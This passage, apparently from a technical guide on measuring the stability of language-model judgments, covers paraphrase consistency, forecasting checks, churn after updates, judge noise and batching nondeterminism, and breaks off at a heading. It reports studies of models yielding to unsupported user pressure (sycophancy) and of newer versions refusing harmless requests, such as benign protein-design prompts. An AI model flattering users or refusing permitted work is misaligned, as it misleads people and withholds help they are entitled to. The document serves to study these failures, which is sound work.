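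The general point is still correct, and a simpler count shows it better. Suppose two models each get six wordings of 100 harmless requests, and each refuses 30 of the 600 prompts. The first refuses all six wordings of five requests, while the second refuses one wording of 30 requests. Both have a refusal rate of 5%, but two wordings of the same request never get different decisions from the first model and get different decisions 10% of the time from the second. A user refused by the second model can therefore usually get help by rephrasing, which doesn't work with the first.

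The Confusion Index doesn't reliably distinguish these two models. It takes the nearest accepted prompts from the whole collection, so the first model's refusals get a score even though that model never accepted another wording of the same request. The score also rises as the tokens of the two prompts become less alike, whereas a contradiction is most obvious when the prompts are nearly identical. Counting mixed decisions within each group of rewordings avoids both problems and works for closed models, whose token embeddings are not public.

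Anonto and colleagues also report that Mistral's refusals of safe paraphrases counted as confused more often than its refusals of risky-looking ones (59.4% against 27.8%), but the counts are small, at 19 of 32 and 5 of 18. The safe paraphrases also shared more wording with their originals. Among those that shared little, 3 of 11 refusals counted as confused, about the same rate as for the risky-looking prompts. The highest rate, 9 of 14, was in the group whose meaning had drifted, where a different decision may have been correct.

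### Question order, reasoning and conversation history

The order of questions should often make no difference either. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave language models two personality questionnaires designed for people, with 71 statements in total. The model rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers presented the statements one at a time, in 250 random orders, at temperature 0. The model could see its earlier answers, so the order could affect later ones.

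Reordering alone shifted the personality scores. Larger models were steadier, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on individual questions. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the rest of the time has a standard deviation of 0.3, and two of its answers chosen at random differ 18% of the time. That much variation is small on a five-point scale, but it would matter for a yes-or-no safety decision.

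Reasoning before answering usually made the ratings more variable. This held for reasoning versions of Qwen 3, DeepSeek and Claude, and the ratings from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models varied more as the models reasoned more. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification each time, which leads to a different answer. They ran this part at a temperature of 0.6, so the variation includes random sampling as well as the effect of order. In most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 models, reasoning also made the model more certain of each token it wrote. High certainty about the tokens therefore doesn't reliably show that a model would give the same rating if asked again.

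In Suzuki's test on regulatory documents, by contrast, verdicts became less stable when models reasoned less. This may be because reasoning helps a model check a document against a requirement, whereas it has nothing to check when judging a statement about its own personality.

Keeping the conversation history, rather than asking each question in a new conversation, made ratings more variable in 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable in four larger ones. The larger models may have matched new ratings to their earlier answers, which would make ratings steadier within a conversation but could also preserve an early mistake.

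Tosato and colleagues' data are too narrow to support their conclusion that current language models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. Their questionnaires record what a model writes about itself, which may differ from how it treats a user's request. Stability also improved with model size, which suggests that at least some of the instability does not come from the architecture.

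### Linked questions that need no known answer

The probability that an event happens by 2030 cannot be lower than the probability that it happens by 2028, because anything that has happened by 2028 has also happened by 2030. If a model gives 40% for 2028 and 30% for 2030, a tester can know years in advance that at least one forecast is off by 5 points or more, since the closest consistent pair is 35% and 35%. The inconsistency doesn't show which forecast is wrong.

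Fluri and colleagues developed this idea for tasks where models may become better than people, leaving nobody able to check individual answers. They look for a relation between inputs that guarantees a relation between the correct outputs. If the model's outputs break the second relation even once, the model has made an error. Passing any number of these checks doesn't prove that the model is always consistent, let alone correct.

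They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board should not change the evaluation. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

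They used four checks for forecasts. The table shows the share of cases in which the violation was above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Different wordings get the same probability. | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A total, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, never falls over time. | 42.0% | 16.0% |
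| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The monotonicity questions also covered sports records, where the rule can fail because officials sometimes annul a record for doping. A tester should look for such exceptions before counting violations as errors. Linked questions about one event also need to define it the same way and use the same cut-off for evidence.

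Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks and a common scale. They treat the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculate the profit that a trader could make whatever happens. If a model gives an event the probability *p* and its opposite the probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is

$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

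This is zero when *p* + *q* = 1. It is about 0.01 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.06 for 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs have totals that differ from 1 by 0.1, but the second scores higher because an error of that size matters more near 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues use 0.01 as the threshold for a violation. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check in 52–58% of cases.

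Newer forecasters can still give inconsistent probabilities. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a system that combines GPT-5.1 with news searches. The probabilities it gave an event and its opposite should have added up to 1, but they missed by an average squared gap of 0.047, or typically about 22 percentage points. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), however, reports excellent consistency for most of the models it tested. It compares different outcomes of a single event, such as bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 or above $220,000. A model that sees such outcomes together can easily put them in order, whereas Yuan and colleagues had their system forecast each question separately. To learn how a model treats unconnected users, a tester should therefore put each linked question in its own conversation.

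Chance causes some of the violations. Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations in their paraphrase check. In Yuan and colleagues' test, averaging ten forecasts for each question reduced violations by 42% for probabilities that should add up to 1 and by 53% for those that should rise in order. Violations that remain after averaging are better evidence that the model treats the linked questions differently.

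### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check, the paraphrase check and the check on 2028 and 2030. It fails the check on conditional probabilities, which requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B), because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may help explain why that check was the most informative in Paleka and colleagues' study. Its violations correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so models with more violations tended to forecast slightly better on the news questions.

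Removing the violations doesn't guarantee better forecasts either. When Yuan and colleagues asked a language model without special training to reconcile the linked forecasts, it removed every violation, but the forecasting error rose by 4%. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set also removed every violation and reduced the error by 3%. Averaging ten forecasts left about half the violations but reduced the error by 7%. A consistency score is useful for finding errors before the outcome is known, but ranking these three methods by it alone would put averaging last, although it produced the most accurate forecasts.

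### Reversals across turns

In a conversation, a model can also change its judgment because the user objects. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. In the debate part, they told a model to defend a position and then had the user disagree four times in identical words, without giving an argument.

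They measure *Turn of Flip*, how long the model holds its position before first departing from it, and *Number of Flip*, how often its position changes between successive replies.

The table applies both measures to four conversations, with Turn of Flip as the number of replies before the first departure.

| Position in the five replies | Turn of Flip | Number of Flip |
|---|---|---|
| Kept throughout | 5 | 0 |
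| Kept once, then abandoned for good | 1 | 1 |
| Kept once, abandoned once, then restored | 1 | 2 |
| Never kept | 0 | 0 |

A model that recovers from a lapse gets a worse Number of Flip score than one that gives in permanently, and a model that never holds the position gets a perfect score. Number of Flip therefore needs to be read together with the number of turns a model holds out. In the debates, Qwen2.5-7B held out for 0.83 turns on average and changed position 2.63 times, while the 72-billion-parameter version held out for 4.90 turns and changed position 0.02 times. The user's message asked the model to "share your thoughts", which a model could reasonably take as permission to drop the assigned position.

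Some models change their answer even when nobody objects. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) compares every conversation with a copy that omits the user's objection but asks the model to answer again. The effect of the objection is the share of answers that change with it minus the share that change without it. On long calculations, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in the copies. A plain flip rate would have counted such changes as effects of the objection.

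Huang and Zhang tested 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 such replays. The table gives the effect, in percentage points, of two kinds of objection to a moral judgment. The user either states the opposite opinion fairly confidently or mildly questions the answer without offering an alternative.

| Model | Opposite opinion | Mild challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
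| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The model rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, so testing with only one kind can lead to choosing the wrong model. The effects were about 40 points larger on questions where the model's repeated answers were divided. On ten such questions, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the opposite opinion almost every time it was presented with one.

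### Pressure and good reasons

A reversal is a fault only if the model had no good reason for it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes Bayes' rule as an ideal standard, because it gives the correct change in a probability after new evidence. Suppose users object to wrong answers three times as often as to right ones. After an objection, a model that was 80% confident in a yes-or-no answer should drop to 57% and keep its answer, while a model that was 60% confident should drop to 33% and change it. An objection with no argument behind it can therefore justify a reversal when the model was unsure, so the reversals on divided questions are weaker evidence of a fault. Repeating the same objection adds little evidence, because it comes from the same person with the same information.

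Nobody knows exactly how informative a user's objection is. Testers can avoid this problem by using questions with a known answer, which let them see whether reversals lead toward the truth. A plain flip rate would count reversals in either direction as the same fault. On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, the opposite opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 points. Under most of the polite objections, it showed new calculations in 70–91% of its replies, compared with 15% without an objection. Of the replies with new calculations, 85–94% ended on the correct side. Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and most of its reversals came without visible calculation.

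Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, make the same distinction in everyday conversations. In one example, a manager suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should not agree merely because the manager insists, but it should change its view if the manager produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with five user messages each. On average, the models gave in to unsupported pressure in 33% of the conversations about sycophancy, while all eight accepted good evidence every time.

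The 33% rate of yielding is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two candidate scenarios for each slot and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one of them, kept that one. The perfect result on evidence may mean that the evidence was too obvious to separate good models from stubborn ones. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced yielding from 33% to 5%, but it made most models more likely to ignore or dismiss users' feelings.

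Testing both kinds of reversal matters because a remedy for one can damage the other. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* finds that yielding to users and learning from new information in a conversation depend on partly overlapping components inside a model. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore measures how often a user's doubt turns a correct answer into a wrong one and how often real evidence turns a wrong answer into a correct one. It presents the evidence once as a reference note and once as the user's own claim, to test whether the model responds to the content or to its source. A model that never changes its answer scores 0% on both rates, which is the best possible result on the first and the worst on the second.

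## Measuring change when a model is retrained or replaced

Judgments that stay the same throughout a conversation can still change when the developer retrains or replaces the model. *Churn* is the share of cases on which the old and new versions decide differently. Some churn is intended, because a new version can't correct errors without changing decisions. The harmful changes are *negative flips*, cases that the old version judged correctly and the new version judges wrongly.

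Suppose two updates each raise accuracy from 90% to 92% on the same 1,000 cases.

| | Update 1 | Update 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after (gained) | 20 | 70 |
| Right before, wrong after (lost) | 0 | 50 |
| Right both times | 900 | 850 |
| Wrong both times | 80 | 30 |
| Churn | 2% | 12% |

The change in accuracy shows only the number of cases gained minus the number lost, which is 20 for both updates. Churn can't be smaller than the change in accuracy or larger than the sum of the two error rates, but these limits are often far apart. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an update from 90% to 91% accuracy can change anywhere from 1% to 19% of the decisions.

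The counts also show how strong the evidence of an improvement is. If an update made the model neither better nor worse, gained and lost cases would be about equally common. A split as uneven as 20 to 0 would occur about twice in a million tests, but one as uneven as 70 to 50 would occur about 8% of the time. The same two-point gain is therefore strong evidence that update 1 improved the model, but weak evidence that update 2 did.

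*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) focuses on negative flips because people who work with a model learn which cases it gets right. A doctor who trusts a model on simple fractures may not notice that the new version misses some. When there are more than two labels, churn also includes changes from one wrong label to another, which Adam and colleagues consider harmless.

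### Models built from different samples

Retraining can change a person's score even if the method and the population stay the same, because the training data contain different people. (This differs from a score that moves while the model stays fixed.) Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend measuring this with a bootstrap, which simulates new training data by resampling the existing data:

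1. Use the finished model to predict the risk of every person in its training data.
2. Draw a sample of the same size from those people at random, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Build a new model from this sample, repeating the original procedure exactly, including any automatic choice of variables or settings.
4. Use the new model to predict the risk of every person in the original data.
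5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
6. Compare each person's new predictions with the original one.

Let $\hat p_i$ be person *i*'s original risk and $\hat p_{bi}$ the risk from new model *b*, out of *B* new models. The *mean absolute prediction error* for that person is

$$\text{MAPE}_i=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left|\hat p_{bi}-\hat p_i\right|.$$

A person's *classification instability index* is the share of new models that put them on the other side of the decision threshold from the original model. Suppose doctors treat patients whose risk is at least 0.1, and the original model gives a patient a risk of 0.2. If 40 of 200 new models put her below 0.1, her index is 0.2. Two new models chosen at random would disagree with each other about her 32% of the time, which is more often than a new model disagrees with the original.

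Riley and Collins applied the procedure to the records of 40,830 heart attack patients, about 7% of whom died within 30 days. They predicted those deaths from seven variables, such as age and low blood pressure, and then repeated the procedure with only 300 of the patients.

| | 40,830 patients | 300 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,851 | 21 |
| Mean absolute prediction error, average | 0.0027 | 0.03 |
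| Mean absolute prediction error, highest for any patient | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The average error of 0.03 is more than two-fifths of the average risk of 0.07. In the small sample, a patient with an original risk of 0.5 got predictions from 0.1 to 0.8, so the patient could appear to be at low or high risk depending on which 300 people were in the study.

AUROC, the usual accuracy measure, did not reveal this instability in a companion paper. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) built a similar model from 500 of the patients. Its AUROC was 0.82, slightly better than the 0.80 of the model built from all of them, and 95% of the bootstrap models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. But for a patient with an original risk of 0.2, the predictions ranged from about 0 to 0.8, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for the full data. With a treatment threshold of 0.1,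 some patients with an original risk of 0.2 had a 15–20% chance of falling below it in a different model.

Changing a model's settings can reduce instability, as can a larger sample. Riley and Collins built a random forest from 752 patients with the software's default settings, and the average error was 0.047. Limiting the depth of the trees reduced it to 0.019. Some instability is harmless because it never moves a patient's risk across the treatment threshold.

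The bootstrap covers only changes that come from sampling the same population. It can't predict what happens when a hospital starts admitting different patients or a developer switches methods. The index also doesn't show which classification is correct, so it can indicate a risk of churn but can't count negative flips.

### Predicting and reducing negative flips

Models can also disagree when they learn from the same data, because training usually involves random choices. Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested whether such disagreements reveal which cases a later update will flip. They trained a neural network repeatedly on the same data to get a set of about equally accurate models, and called a case ambiguous if any two of them disagreed about it. They then simulated a small update, which expanded the training data from 95% of the full dataset to all of it, and a large update, which expanded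 it from half to all.

| Data | Ambiguous cases | Churn, small update | Flips that were ambiguous, small update | Churn, large update | Flips that were ambiguous, large update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4.7% | 2.8% | 73% | 5.8% | 58% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 2.9% | 85% | 5.0% | 47% |
| Mortgages | 2.1% | 0.7% | 78% | 4.2% | 68% |

A random 5% of cases would contain only about 5% of the flips, so the ambiguous cases are a useful list of decisions to check after a small update. The list is less reliable after a large update, where about half of the credit flips were not on it. The 68% for mortgages looks too high, since a set that covers 2.1% of cases can contain at most half of a set that covers 4.2%.

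Watson-Daniels and colleagues prove that if the models in the set differ only in their random choices, each has the same expected churn against any later model, so a developer can't reduce churn on average by choosing a different one before release.

Adam and colleagues compared several ways to reduce negative flips after training on additional data. *Distillation* trains the new model partly to copy the old one's outputs, but a model that copies too closely can't learn much from the new data. An *ensemble* averages several models, which reduces random differences, but the old version must also be an ensemble. Their own method keeps the old model alongside the new one and chooses between the two models' answers. One variant accepts the new answer only if the new model is more confident, both at the end of training and on average during it.

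On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ordinary retraining caused negative flips on 6.4% of images. Distillation reduced this to 4.4%, an ensemble to 2.2% and the confidence rule to 2.0%. Another variant trained a small network to combine the two models' outputs while staying close to the old model's, which reduced the rate to 0.6%.

Adam and colleagues found that the confidence rule blocked about as many of the new model's corrections as its new errors, so accuracy stayed about the same. Reports should therefore give accuracy alongside the negative-flip rate, as with other stability measures. Running both models also doubles the computation for every decision. The experiments cover only one update. After a second update, users would be used to the combined decisions of two models, and preserving those could require running three.

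### Language models that change without the user's action

A hospital that trains its own risk model decides when to replace it. A company that uses a language model over the internet has less control, because the provider can update the model, retire it or change the filters and software around it.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. So between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions were negative flips, answered correctly in March and incorrectly in June, depending on how many answers changed from one wrong option to another.

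They also compared two runs of the same version as a baseline. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between versions, whereas runs of the same version differed on 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June, so most of the change came from the update. Such baselines are still uncommon, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes this one as the closest published counterpart to its own test of an unchanged model.

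The paper's most famous result was that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that every number in the first version of this test was prime. It also reports a test on 500 composite numbers, in which the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". Neither version could really do the task, but a test with only primes made the change in guessing look like a loss of ability.

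Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers and still found a fall from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two results probably differ because the essay used only composites without small factors, while Chen and colleagues included easy ones such as 16,450, many of which the March version could recognise. The size of the measured drop therefore depends heavily on the choice of test cases.

The essay also objects that the first version judged code by whether it ran as delivered. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, so the share that ran fell from 52% to 10%. In the revised paper, removing the marks raised the June figure to 70%, better than in March. The update was an improvement for a programmer who copies the code by hand, but it would have broken a system that runs the output automatically.

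Studies from 2026 find that refusals still change between versions, though not always in the same direction. Weidener and colleagues gave three successive versions of Claude Opus the same 141 protein-design prompts, five times each. The prompts covered harmless human proteins, dangerous pathogens and toxins. The table compares 703 matched pairs of responses.

| | Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Opus 4.6 to 4.7 |
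|---|---|---|
| Newly refused | 3 | 112 |
| No longer refused | 3 | 1 |
| Churn | 0.9% | 16.1% |
| Overall refusal rate | 75.0% to 75.0% | 75.0% to 90.9% |

By majority vote over the five runs, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and 21 of those were about harmless human proteins. Opus 4.6 already refused every prompt in the highest-risk group, so being stricter gained nothing there. Nearly all the refusals came with the same kind of reason, so the change may again come more from Anthropic's filter than from the model, though either cause has the same effect on a laboratory whose software depends on the answers.

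In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), by contrast, newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour is more stable within a family of models than between families. For example, unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.62% in Llama 2 7B to 8.61% in Llama 3.1 8B. But these are averages, so the two models could have disagreed about whether to refuse on anywhere from 2% to 15% of the prompts.

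### Changes behind an unchanged name

Some providers offer dated model names, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which are supposed to always refer to the same version. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether the behaviour behind this name stayed the same. The model had to decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch was identical in every request, but the founder's name and university varied. Facchini made 5,400 requests in September 2025 and repeated them in September 2026 and again five weeks later.

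In 2025 the model gave founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money. A year later this advantage was 0.37, and an advantage for founders with French names had fallen from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of all nine effects found a difference that chance would produce about once in 200 tests. No single effect passed the strictest test, so the evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for a change in any one effect. The repeat after five weeks showed no detectable change.

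The model chose to invest every time in both years, and only the amounts changed. A test that recorded only the yes-or-no decision would have missed this change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias in moral judgments halved between June and August while another stayed exactly the same. A single summary figure could also have missed that change.

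Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI replaced the model or changed how it runs, and the 2025 test didn't record which version the service reported. A year later, customers could no longer use the other three models from 2025 in the way they had been tested.

Short-term instability can also look like an update. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite universities fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in five weeks. But it had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September test, so Facchini attributes the later fall to instability rather than a lasting change.

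Other reports of hidden updates are harder to interpret. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They accessed the model through a name that OpenAI can redirect to a newer version, so the change may have been an ordinary update. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o and found a strong effect in eight runs in May but none in eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent update, but a fault in the test software could also explain an effect of exactly zero in every June run.

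### A regression test for an update

In software engineering, a regression test checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work. The same idea applies to a model's judgments:

1. Choose the cases before seeing the new version's answers, and write down the correct decision for each. Include many cases that the old version gets right, because only those can become negative flips.
2. Run the old version several times on each case, in two batches on different days.
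3. Run the new version the same number of times, with the same settings and the same labelling judge. Do this on the same day as one of the old batches, so that other changes in the service are less likely to affect the comparison.
4. Count gained and lost cases between the old and new versions.
5. Count them in the same way between the two batches of the old version. This is the baseline.
6. Read the lost cases and sort them by type and seriousness.

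The baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose the old version is always right on 850 of 1,000 cases, always wrong on 50 and right half the time on the other 100. The update corrects 45 of the cases that were always wrong, breaks 25 that were always right and leaves the rest alone. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. On average, comparing single runs gives these counts:

| Comparison | Gained | Lost |
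|---|---|---|
| Old version with itself | 25 | 25 |
| Old version with new version | 70 | 50 |

These are the figures for update 2 at the start of this section, but half of the 50 lost cases would have been lost without any update, and a single comparison can't show which half.

Repeated runs can separate real losses from random ones. Suppose the tester runs each version ten times and counts a case as lost only if the old version was right at least eight times and the new version at most twice. If both versions are right half the time on a case, it has about a 0.3% chance of meeting this rule by accident. The 100 random cases would then add less than one false loss on average, instead of 25, and the rule would still catch all 25 real losses.

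This strict rule misses smaller declines. If a model used to refuse a dangerous request every time and now refuses it 70% of the time, the case doesn't count as lost, although a user who repeats the request will soon get an answer. For serious cases, the tester should also list every drop in the success rate and compare the list with the drops between the two old batches.

Changes in refusals need to be counted separately for harmful and harmless requests. Negative flips include both lost refusals of harmful requests and new refusals of harmless ones. In a combined count, the 21 harmless prompts that Opus 4.7 newly refused would look like an improvement in safety.

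A company should run its baseline for this comparison before the provider retires the old model, and keep the full responses, the date and the version name that the service returns. To catch unannounced changes, it can repeat a smaller set of cases on a schedule. This can be inexpensive. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) runs fixed public tests on each new release for a few dollars per model or less. Public tests let other people check the results, but a later model may have seen them in training, so it is worth keeping some cases private.

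## Separating an unstable model from an unstable measurement

All these tests count changed labels, but a label can change even when the model's judgment hasn't. The labelling judge may have made a mistake, or a busy server may have rounded the model's calculations differently. The same model also shows more flips in a test with more runs.

### Errors by the labelling judge

Suppose a model refuses a prompt all 20 times, but the judge mislabels 2% of responses at random. The chance that all 20 labels are right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so this stable prompt appears to flip about a third of the time. The labeling errors have less effect on the pairwise flip probability, which is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%, regardless of the number of runs.

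The simplest check is to have the judge label the same text more than once. Larsen's small models flipped on 18–28% of harmful prompts, and because they sometimes gave identical responses to the same prompt, Larsen could check the judge without extra runs. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels for nine of them. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at that temperature therefore came from the judge alone. If the judge were equally inconsistent across all 876 prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81 flips. This estimate is rough because it rests on nine cases and identical responses may be easier or harder to label than others. Larsen left the judge's temperature at its default of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

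The judge was much more consistent on Llama 3.1, with mixed labels for only 1 of 643 prompts. Across all temperatures, it labeled identical responses differently in 0.44% of pairs for Llama and 3.61% of pairs for Qwen. Anyone comparing two models should therefore measure the judge's noise separately for each.

If there are two possible labels, and the judge's errors are independent and equally common for both, the tester can remove this noise from the flip probability:

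$$F=\frac{F_{\text{obs}}-J}{1-2J}.$$

$F_{\text{obs}}$ is the measured pairwise flip probability, and $J$ is how often two of the judge's verdicts on the same text differ. If $F_{\text{obs}}$ is 10% and $J$ is 4%, the model's own flip probability is about 6.5%.

Relabelling can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as judges of which of two answers was better. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were among the most repeatable, with a reliability above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a fair judge would have chosen each position 50% of the time, but Gemini chose one position about 63% of the time and Qwen about 69%.

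### Comparing two judges

A second judge can expose some of these consistent mistakes. Larsen also had Llama 3.1 70B label the responses of two of the models. The table counts the 35,005 responses with valid labels from both judges.

| Llama's label | Haiku: refusal | Haiku: partial answer | Haiku: full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 27,933 | 1,580 | 940 |
| Partial answer | 197 | 1,842 | 558 |
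| Full compliance | 6 | 532 | 1,417 |

The judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses. That sounds high, but most responses were refusals, so two judges who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would also agree often. Llama labelled 87.0% of the responses as refusals and Haiku 80.4%, so by chance alone both would say "refusal" 69.9% of the time. Adding the other two labels brings chance agreement to 71.2%. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining agreement that the judges achieved:

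$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.891-0.712}{1-0.712}=0.62.$$

In this formula, $p_o$ is how often the judges agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the judges agreed no more often than they would by chance.

The two judges agreed much less often on full compliance than on refusals. At least one judge found full compliance in 3,453 responses, but both did in only 1,417 of them (41%). The equivalent share for refusals was 91%. The any-flip share for Llama 3.1 8B also depended on the judge, at 27.3% with Haiku and 32% with Llama 70B.

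When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the average any-flip share for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating that drop as a measure of judge noise, because the filter may also remove responses that really were borderline. The filter also leaves fewer responses per prompt, which by itself lowers the any-flip share.

Judges tend to be inconsistent on particular items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges running at a temperature of 1 changed their verdicts on unchanged answers about 14% of the time on average, but the median task's rate was only 4% or 6%, depending on the judge. If the hard-to-label responses come from borderline prompts, judge noise will look like a model whose judgments change on those prompts. Someone should therefore read the flipped cases, as reviewers did with the video frames.

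Human labels can also correct the overall failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating two properties of the judge from a human-labelled sample. For a safety test, these are the share of real failures that it detects, $q_1$, and the share of safe responses that it passes, $q_0$. If the judge reports a failure rate of *p*, the standard correction is

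$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

With *p* = 5%, $q_0$ = 98% and $q_1$ = 90%, the corrected failure rate is 3.4%. If $q_0$ is really 95%, the corrected rate is zero. A small human-labelled sample often can't distinguish 98% from 95%, so the interval around the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

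Even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, responses to identical prompts can differ because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a typical computer gives 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). A language model adds long lists of numbers to choose each token, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the result. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the response may then differ too.

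Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the order of the additions changes mainly because of *batching*. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software splits up the additions differently depending on how many requests there are. That number depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. A common explanation is that a chip's parallel units finish in an unpredictable sequence, but the lab got the same result to the last digit when it repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same data.

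The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The lab repeated the test with *batch-invariant* software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. This software is slower. In a separate test, it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

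Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, show how close in probability two tokens have to be for batching to change which one ranks first. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each text twice alone and once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs always agreed, so any difference in the batched run came from batching. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), always where it was at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. If changes were independent at that rate, a 300-token response would have about a 43% chance of containing at least one.

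A tester can miss the effect by happening to choose a text length or batch size at which it doesn't appear. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 altered the calculation at more than half of the positions, but a batch of 32 altered none. With 512 tokens, none of the batch sizes tested made any difference.

### When batching changes a refusal

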